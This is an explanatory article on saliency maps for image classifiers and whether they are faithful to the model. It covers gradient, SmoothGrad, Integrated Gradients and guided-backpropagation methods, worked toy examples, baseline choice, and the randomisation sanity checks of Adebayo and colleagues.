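# Perturbation-based explanation and gradient saliency: what makes an explanation of a classifier faithful

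## Classifiers, saliency maps and faithfulness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cow" or "locomotive". Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are trained on a large collection of labelled images rather than being programmed with hand-written rules. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the labels. The trained network can be very accurate even though its makers may not know what in a given photograph led to its decision. A saliency map is one attempt to explain that decision. It is an image of the same shape as the photograph, in which bright areas mark the pixels that mattered to the decision.

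A doctor may use a saliency map to check whether a classifier's diagnosis rests on the tissue or on a label the scanner printed in the corner, and a developer may use one to find the cause of a mistake. Both need the map to describe the classifier accurately. Researchers have long disputed whether the usual maps do, and Fong and Vedaldi (2017) objected in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that most of them were heuristic pictures with no clear meaning.

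### Scores and gradients

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each class, called the classifier score for that class and image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, which returned 1,000 scores for each photograph.

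The score comes in two forms. The raw number is the logit, which can have any size and either sign. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

It matters whether an explanation targets a class's logit or its probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Suppose an image gets a logit of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "bird". The probability of "dog" is then 0.88. If the image is altered so that the "cat" logit falls to 1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98. Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images typical of a class, because a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the other classes' logits. Later researchers have used both logits and probabilities, and an explanation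 of a probability is partly an explanation of the competing classes.

The gradient of the score is a list of derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. For example, suppose a toy network has two pixels, a and b, and one internal unit h that outputs 2a − b when that is positive and zero otherwise. The score is 3h + b. When both pixels are 1, h outputs 1 and the score is 4. Pixel a affects the score only through h, so its derivative is 2 × 3 = 6. Pixel b affects the score both through h, which contributes −1 × 3 = −3, and directly, which contributes +1, so its derivative is −2.

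Backpropagation applies this calculation to a whole network, working from the output back to the input. It multiplies the derivatives along each route and then adds the results over all routes. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative for every pixel. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, while a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the pixels. These derivatives hold only for small changes to the given image. In the toy network, if pixel a had been 0.4, h would have been off and the derivative for a would have been zero.

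### Two families of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a number meant to express how much that feature contributed to the score. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute attributions, and most belong to one of two families.

One family of methods uses derivatives or activations (the outputs of internal units) read from the network as it processes the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, combines the two. It weights the activations of a late layer by their average gradients to produce a coarse map. Some papers, including *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), treat activation methods as a separate family. But Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that computing either kind of map requires access to the model's gradients, intermediate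 activations or weights.

Perturbation methods change the image in a specified way, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. If covering a patch with a grey square lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, that patch gets an importance score of 0.6. The simplest versions require only submitting images and reading scores, so they work even on a black box, such as a model that a company offers only through a web service.

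Perturbation methods are slow because each change to the input needs its own run. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report that a single image can take hours. They also found that the result depends heavily on how much is removed at a time. When they covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only for the bigger squares. Backpropagation methods are much faster, but they judged that the resulting values can hardly be related to any actual change in the output.

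Grouping explanation methods by how they work does not give exactly the same groups as sorting them by what access to the model they need. Fong and Vedaldi explain a decision by changing the image, so theirs is a perturbation method. But they search for the best change by following the gradient, so in practice they need derivatives too.

A more important difference is that the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, while removal measures the effect of losing the input entirely. The two can therefore rank inputs differently even in a simple model, with no error in either calculation. Ancona and colleagues use a model that forecasts a saver's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so by the gradient the second investment matters almost ten times as much. But if the saver put 1,000 into the first and 10 into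 the second, removing the first lowers the forecast by 1,050 and removing the second lowers it by 100. By removal, the first investment matters about ten times as much.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) centers on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. The paper is about language systems, but researchers who study image classifiers need the distinction just as much.

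Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process", which leaves open how far inside the network one has to look. For saliency maps, a less demanding definition is usually enough. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Behaviour* here means how outputs depend on inputs, regardless of the computation in between. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of explanations in mammography, describes the issue more plainly as whether a map marks the pixels the classifier uses.

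Suppose that nearly all the dogs in a training set stand on grass, and that the classifier has come to rely on the grass. Suppose also that a saliency map for an image of a dog on a lawn shows a crisp outline of the dog, brightest around the eyes and muzzle. The map looks right but misrepresents what the classifier relies on. A faithful map would highlight the lawn and leave the dog dark, even though it would look broken.

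Some image classifiers recognise objects by their surroundings or by other incidental features of the picture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave examples of cows that recognition software identified on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified on a beach. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that won a well-known image recognition contest and recognised boats by the water around them and horses by a photographer's copyright mark that appeared on many horse pictures. They call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports the same problem in CLIP, a newer model trained on images paired with text, whose top guesses for pictures with a railway track in the background were "locomotive",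 "bullet train" and "freight car".

It is less clear whether saliency maps expose this kind of reliance. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

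The researchers then computed maps for all the networks by five backpropagation methods, and the watermark stood out in all of them. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, and its correlation with the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces sharp contours without using a classifier.

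The maps hardly differed between networks that used the watermark differently, and this counts against the maps. A bright watermark was not necessarily an error in itself, since a network may respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class, for instance to cancel it out.

Other evidence supports the maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a classifier of dogs and birds on misleading backgrounds, and the maps did put weight on the background. A highlighted background is good evidence that the classifier relies on it if the same method does not highlight that background for a classifier that ignores it.

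A sensible-looking map can also mislead people because they see the map for only one class. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

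Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They also warn against treating usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

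### Why there is no answer key

Checking a classifier's answer is easy in principle because a person has labelled the photograph, for example as "dog", but there is no label showing which pixels produced the score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply such labels, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Comparing a saliency map with a hand-drawn outline of the object doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car by the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but it would score badly against the outline of the car. The outline is also the same for every classifier, whatever each has learned. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI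 Methods*, trace the confusion to the term "ground truth", which can mean either the features that make the label correct in the world or the features that influence the model's output. A hand-drawn outline is at best a guide to the features that make the label correct.

Knowing every weight and activation in a network does not settle how to attribute its output to the pixels. Someone still has to reduce those values to one number per pixel, and there is more than one legitimate way to do so. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1. An attribution needs a baseline, a reference input to measure from. Measured from (0, 0), the output has risen by 1, neither input could have raised it alone, and a standard method gives each of them one half. Measured from (1, 0), only the second input has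 changed, and it gets all the credit. Both attributions add up to the change in output, and both are correct for the function. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, hold that only perfect knowledge of a model could supply true explanation labels. The product example suggests that even perfect knowledge is not enough without a choice of baseline.

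The most direct test is to remove the grass and see how the score changes. But removing part of a photograph means putting something else in its place. A dog above a flat grey rectangle is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing grass. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial images, from which they can remove a component cleanly, but their results are therefore about classifiers of artificial images, not photographs.

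Every judgement of faithfulness relies on an indirect test, and each test rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg grouped the tests by these assumptions. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so they reject a method that explains the two differently. Others assume that a model reasons alike on similar inputs when it makes the same decision on them, so they check whether the explanations of near-identical inputs agree. A third group erases the top-ranked parts of an input and expects the decision to change. This test assumes that each part contributes independently of the rest, which is false even for x₁ × x₂. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful.

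Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Hedström and colleagues compared three ways of making saliency maps for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the plain gradient came first or last depending on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues likewise show that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

A bright patch on a dog's head in a saliency map can mean several things. It may mean that small changes to those pixels would change the score the most, that the score would drop sharply without the head, or that the head alone would keep the score high. One of these claims can be true and another false for the same classifier and photograph. When someone reports that a map is faithful, readers therefore need to know which claim was tested and how.

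## Gradient saliency maps and the charge that their meaning is unclear

The gradient saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues starts from a classifier simple enough to explain by reading its weights. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues took it as evident that the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most to the class.

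A deep network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But very close to a given image x₀ the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, and the first-order Taylor approximation describes that classifier:

score(x) ≈ score(x₀) + gradient at x₀ · (x − x₀)

The gradient now stands where w stood, so Simonyan and colleagues read the size of each derivative as the importance of that input number.

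"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" makes a map by picking a class, usually the network's top guess, and backpropagating from its logit to the pixels. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and the map records the largest absolute value at that pixel's position. Each published example is the average of ten maps, made from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph.

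They also interpreted the derivative as showing which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The Taylor approximation doesn't imply this, but they had some evidence for it. They entered a contest in locating objects, using the brightest 5% of each map as a first guess at the object and a colour segmentation program to fill in the rest. With five guesses per photograph, their boxes were wrong 46.4% of the time, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained without any boxes, so the maps clearly carry information about where objects are, but this doesn't establish that they show what the classifier relies on.

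### The linear-classifier objection

Andrea Vedaldi, who had helped devise gradient saliency, returned to it four years later with Ruth Fong. They argued that most saliency maps have no clear meaning, but partly exempted the gradient because, unlike several rival methods, it does not alter the rules of backpropagation to get a better-looking picture. Their more specific objection to the gradient concerned the case that had motivated the method.

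The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector w at every image, so the saliency map is always the same and cannot show what in a particular image led to the score. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this happens because the Taylor approximation describes the response to any small displacement of the pixels, including displacements that add something the image does not contain. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They suggest that this could explain why gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses where there is no obvious evidence for the class.

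A score with three features illustrates the objection. Let f = 3a + b + 2c, and take the input a = 0, b = 4, c = 1, which scores 6. The gradient is (3, 1, 2), so it ranks a first and b last. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the score by 0, 4 and 2, which ranks b first and a last. The order is reversed, though both calculations are correct. The gradient suits someone who wants to adjust the input for the most effect per unit, while the removals suit someone who wants to know where the present score of 6 came from.

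Networks add a further difficulty, because their scores can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A classifier with a single input x could have a score that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a gradient map would leave x dark, even though increasing x from 0 raised the score to 1. This is called saturation. A network that already gives "dog" a very high score because of the ears may behave similarly, since fading the ears slightly would not change the score.

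Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in a single feature and the two get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient does not meet this requirement. They also believe that saturation makes gradient maps concentrate on irrelevant features in practice, but their only evidence for this is example pictures.

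### Multiplying, averaging and integrating

The simplest repair multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. Fong and Vedaldi derive this product from a mask that multiplies each pixel by its own number m, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 turns it black. The derivative of the score with respect to m at m = 1 measures how the score responds as m begins to fall, and it equals the pixel's value times the score's ordinary derivative with respect to that pixel. In the three-feature example this gives (0, 4, 2), which matches the effect of removing each feature. For a linear score the match is always exact.

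Multiplying the gradient by the input is not exact for a network, because the derivative still comes from a single point. In the saturation example, the product is 2 × 0 = 0. For the function x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), each input gets 1, so the attributions add up to 2 although the score is only 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is stored as 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They also warn that the products look sharper than plain gradients partly because the photograph is sharp. An edge in the photograph can show up in the product where the gradient has no edge.

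Smilkov and colleagues were more concerned with the speckle in gradient maps. They admitted that it might be faithful, since pixels scattered across the image might be central to the decision. But they suspected that the derivatives were fluctuating with changes to the image too small to matter. To check, they took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to see, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the line between the two versions. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably.

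Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × sum of the gradient maps of n noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. If the signs of the gradients are kept, the average has a definite meaning, because with enough copies it approaches the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score for an image is the average of the original scores over noisy versions of that image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly treats SmoothGrad maps as slightly less precise about local behaviour than the plain gradient, but clearer.

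Smilkov and colleagues based their case for SmoothGrad on how its maps looked. They inspected 200 images and judged the maps more coherent than the alternatives, which is evidence of plausibility. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, used a test that restores pixels in the order a map ranks them and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence returns. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on all six networks. The comparison did not include the plain gradient, so it doesn't show whether smoothing helped or hurt.

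Smoothing also does little about saturation. If the noise in the one-input example has a standard deviation of 0.4, or 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, only about 6 in 1,000 noisy copies would fall below 1, where the score still changes with the input. The averaged derivative would therefore be about 0.006.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting derivatives all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i,

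attribution of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over t from 0 to 1 of the derivative for i at x′ + t(x − x′)

The average is an integral along the straight line between the two points. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score. For x₁ × x₂ measured from (0, 0), the method gives the even split described earlier, so the attributions sum to 1 rather than 2.

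The attributions always sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and users can check their calculations against it. A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise using more if the error is larger.

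They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved four replacements, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a restricted class of methods. But Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms with any baseline, so they don't help in choosing one, and the choice matters even for a linear score. In the three-feature example, a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives attributions of (0, 4, 2), while a baseline of (1, 1, 1) gives (−3, 3, 0). The second set adds up to 0 because the score is 6 at both the baseline and the input. Feature a now counts against the score because its value is below the baseline, and c gets 0 because its value equals the baseline.

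### What a plain gradient does mean

A defender of the plain gradient can accept all these examples and deny that they reveal a fault. The zero derivative at x = 2 correctly shows that a very small change to x would not change the output. A linear classifier has the same map for every image because it does respond to small changes in the same way everywhere. There is also a proof that gradients can answer questions about small changes. On this view, the gradient has an exact meaning, and the mistake is to call it importance. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025), on networks that predict the time until an event such as death, makes the same distinction. It classes the gradient and SmoothGrad as measures of output sensitivity, not as attributions in the classical sense.

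The choice between the two readings is probably unavoidable. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can both describe local sensitivity and let the score be recovered from the map and the input. For example, the local sensitivity of the linear score w · x + b is w regardless of b, so w and x are not enough to recover the score, which also depends on b.

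The defence is sound for the derivative itself. It fits the published maps a little less well, because Simonyan and colleagues discarded the signs, which show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pose a harder test in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, where they ask which function the derivative belongs to.

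Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same quantity g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if g varies from image to image. But it also adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the logits are 3a for "dog" and a for "cat". The gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to (a, b) is (3, 0). Adding 10b to both logits changes that gradient to (3, 10), which makes b look more important than a. Yet the difference between the logits is still 2a, so b has no effect on the classifier's predictions.

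The altered gradient still correctly describes how the altered logit changes, so the defence is still literally true. But it can no longer assume that a small change in a logit means a small change in what the classifier decides. A gradient tied to the decision can be obtained by differentiating the probability, or the difference between two logits, where g cancels out. Many standard methods differentiate a single logit instead. Srinivas and Fleuret list the method of Simonyan and colleagues, SmoothGrad and an earlier method of their own among these.

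Switching to probabilities does not remove every difficulty. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small ripple, ε × sin(mx), to the loss, which for a given class is minus the logarithm of its probability. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the derivative for a pixel by as much as m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while the derivative can change by 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, the ripple completes about six cycles between adjacent grey levels. The gradient would then correctly describe the effect of changes too small for any stored photograph to contain. SmoothGrad would average out such a ripple, and Integrated Gradients would hardly change, because the rises and falls cancel along the path. Neither method would remove a smooth g added to the logits.

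These are constructions, and Srinivas and Fleuret do not claim that ordinary training produces them. They find it puzzling that gradients in practice have so much visible structure, since the classification task does not require it. They propose that a network's logits contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model rather than the basis of the decision.

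Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They trained one ordinary network, one with a penalty that brought the implicit model closer to the real images, one with a penalty that pushed it further away, and one with a penalty on large gradients, which also improved the implicit model. The two networks with the better implicit models had cleaner gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret then used the gradients of all four networks to pick out pixels that the ordinary network did not need. The gradients of the two networks with better implicit models did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients.

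It is odd for one network's gradients to explain another network better than that network's own gradients do. Perhaps networks trained on the same pictures rely on much the same pixels, and the first network's gradients identify them with less noise. Either way, a gradient map with clear structure is weak evidence about the classifier that produced it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid interpreting logit gradients, and the objection also applies to Integrated Gradients when people use it on logits. Sundararajan and colleagues defined that method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but later researchers often use the logit.

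### Choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and that the classifier scores near zero, and they chose a black image for photographs. Myana and colleagues still used a black baseline as standard practice in 2026. But this baseline gives no credit to black pixels, such as those of a black ball, however much the classifier relies on them.

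The choice of baseline greatly affects measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 photographs, using a measure that gives a map a higher score if the classifier's output falls quickly when the top-ranked pixels are removed and recovers quickly when they are restored. Changing only the baseline raised the method's score from 0.156 with all zeros to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

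Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define neutrality by the classifier's output rather than the image's appearance. They argue that a neutral input is one on the decision boundary, where the network gives both classes equal probability. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks a suitable one for each input. This departs from the original advice, because with two classes the probability on the boundary is 0.5, so the attributions account only for the difference from 0.5. They tested the idea on small synthetic problems, so it is unclear how well it would work on photographs.

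*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) applies a similar idea to classifiers with 1,000 classes. It alters the photograph step by step towards an image for which the network gives every class the same probability, and accumulates gradients along the way. The final image serves as the baseline, so nobody has to choose one. But Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against baselines made by small, carefully designed changes that fool the network, because the attributions would then partly reflect those changes. *FRInGe* penalises changes that are not spatially smooth, which should reduce this risk. The method improved clearly on one measure of quality and was only competitive on the others.

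Another approach is to use more than one baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines along the path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, average over images of random noise. They also provide the most careful evidence on what the baseline contributes, by separating two changes that several recent methods had made together. Those methods used a generative model (a network that produces images) to replace both the black image with a new starting point and the straight line with a curved path. If the endpoints are fixed, curving the path cannot change the sum of the attributions. It can only shift attribution between pixels that interact.

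They compared 15 methods on three sets of photographs and two networks. Straightening the curved paths improved most results for one generative model and made no consistent difference for the other. Giving each photograph a starting point computed for a different photograph did not worsen results overall, and it improved them every time on one of the main tests. That test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and averages the class probability during the deletion, so a lower score is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.264 with a black baseline, 0.127 with one image of random noise and 0.090 with the average over 16 noise images. The better of the two generative methods scored 0.136.

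Part of this gain may come from how the test deletes pixels. Kavak and Wachinger replace deleted pixels with the average colour of the training photographs, and their noise baseline is centred on mid-grey, which is fairly close to that average. Attributions measured from this baseline should therefore be good at predicting the effect of the replacement. The test cannot explain the whole gain, because the noise baseline also did best on a measure that deletes nothing and checks whether the map changes when it is computed for a different class.

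In specialised fields, researchers can choose the baseline to suit the comparison they want. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier that looks for tumours in microscope slides. It draws its baseline from slides without tumours, so the attributions describe how a tumour slide differs from a healthy one. It avoids an all-zero baseline, which could have an unintended meaning for that network, and the dataset average, which is skewed towards the more common class. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that an explicit baseline "states the question being asked", but adds that the atmosphere has no obvious null state. A forecaster could use the average weather for that day of the year as the baseline to explain why today is unusual, or a reference forecast to explain why two forecasts disagree.

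## Guided backpropagation and the randomisation tests

Two popular methods change the rules of backpropagation and produce much clearer pictures than the plain gradient. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced DeconvNet in 2014, and Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues combined it with the gradient in the same year to make guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation map of a cat is a recognisable drawing of the cat, while the gradient map is mostly speckle. In 2018 two groups reported that such drawings depend very little on what the classifier has learned.

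### What the two methods change

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only in how they treat the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. On the backward pass, each ReLU receives a number from the layer above. In ordinary backpropagation this number is the derivative of the score with respect to the unit's output. The unit either passes the number down or replaces it with zero, and Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, set out the rule each method uses:

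- The gradient passes the number down if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass.
- DeconvNet passes it down if the number itself is positive, whatever the unit's input was.
- Guided backpropagation passes it down only if both are positive.

By calculus, the gradient through a ReLU that is off is zero, because the ReLU does not respond to a small change in its input. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients, which calculus does not justify, and this discards the routes by which a pixel lowers the score.

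A network with two input pixels, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Each pixel passes through its own ReLU, and a third ReLU takes the difference a − b and outputs the score.

| Pixels (a, b) | Score | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

At (3, 1), brightening b lowers the score, so b's gradient is −1. Both modified methods block this −1 at b's ReLU, so b appears not to matter. At (1, 3), the score no longer responds to either pixel, but DeconvNet gives the same answer as at (3, 1). DeconvNet uses nothing from the forward pass at a ReLU, so in a network of only linear layers and ReLUs, its map is the same for every image. The map can depend on the image only through other layers, chiefly max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values and send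 the backward number to that value's position.

Guided backpropagation uses the image, but its result is not the derivative of the score or, in this example, of any continuous function. It gives (1, 0) where a is larger than b and (0, 0) where b is larger. A function with those derivatives would rise with a on one side of the line a = b and stay constant on the other, so its values on the two sides could not match all along that line. With a single layer of ReLUs, the guided map is the derivative of a different network, one without the negative connections to the output, but this is generally not true with more layers.

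Grad-CAM leaves the backward rules unchanged and computes gradients only back to the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids showing where various patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by the average derivative of the class logit with respect to that grid's values, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

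Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backwards, one layer at a time. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the common principle that each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, which keeps the total the same apart from small losses. Suppose a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed +8 and −2. The simplest rule gives them 8 and −2, while a rule that counts only positive contributions gives them 6 and 0. Ancona and colleagues showed that one common version of LRP equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without constant terms.

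### A proof that the maps recover the image

Nie and colleagues analysed guided backpropagation in an untrained network with random weights. Its first layer applied N filters to every small patch of the image, a ReLU followed, and a last layer combined the results into class logits. They proved that as N grows, the guided backpropagation map for any class approaches the image itself.

The reason is easiest to see for one patch, where the map is a weighted sum of filters. The forward condition keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch. If the filters are random, those kept share a positive component along the patch but otherwise point in all directions, so averaging many of them gives a copy of the patch, up to its contrast. The backward condition keeps only positive weights, so the copies don't cancel. The class affects only these weights, and with many filters their exact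 values have little effect on the map.

The picture disappears if either condition is missing. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which cancel the copies and leave noise. DeconvNet drops the forward condition, so its filters point in all directions and also average out to noise. Adding max-pooling restores the picture for DeconvNet, because pooling tends to select places where a filter responded positively, much as the forward condition does.

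Small filters also matter, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer of them. Nie and colleagues estimate that reproducing a 3 × 3 pixel colour patch with an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of 1,000 filters. In their experiments, a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a cat, while one with 4,096 units, each connected to every pixel, produced only noise.

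The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Training makes filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the map omits patches without those patterns and becomes a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues also found that in VGG-16, a standard classifier of photographs, the weights leading into two units of a late layer had almost the same distribution. They inferred that the map should be nearly the same for every class. Two units are weak evidence for this, but the inference was consistent with their measurements. Across 10,000 photographs, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more than the guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps did.

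They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, even though the predicted class had changed.

The guided map depends on some of the weights. Randomising only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 blurred it, while randomising the final layers had almost no effect. The map seems to show what passes through the convolutional layers, but little about how the final layers turn this into a class.

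### Destroying what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed this kind of comparison into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A developer who uses a map to debug a classifier wants to know what the classifier has learned, so a map that stays the same after that learning is destroyed cannot help.

Their first test replaced trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, recomputed the map, and continued downwards until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, which was trained on the same kind of 1,000-class photograph collection that Simonyan and colleagues used. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

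They compared each new map with the original using four measures. The first two are rank correlations, one calculated on the signed attributions and the other on their absolute values. Rank correlation orders the pixels by value and compares the two orders, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, spreads and patterns of matching patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check the scale, they also compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

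The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the randomisation proceeded, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any of the networks, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM presumably failed because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with random weights.

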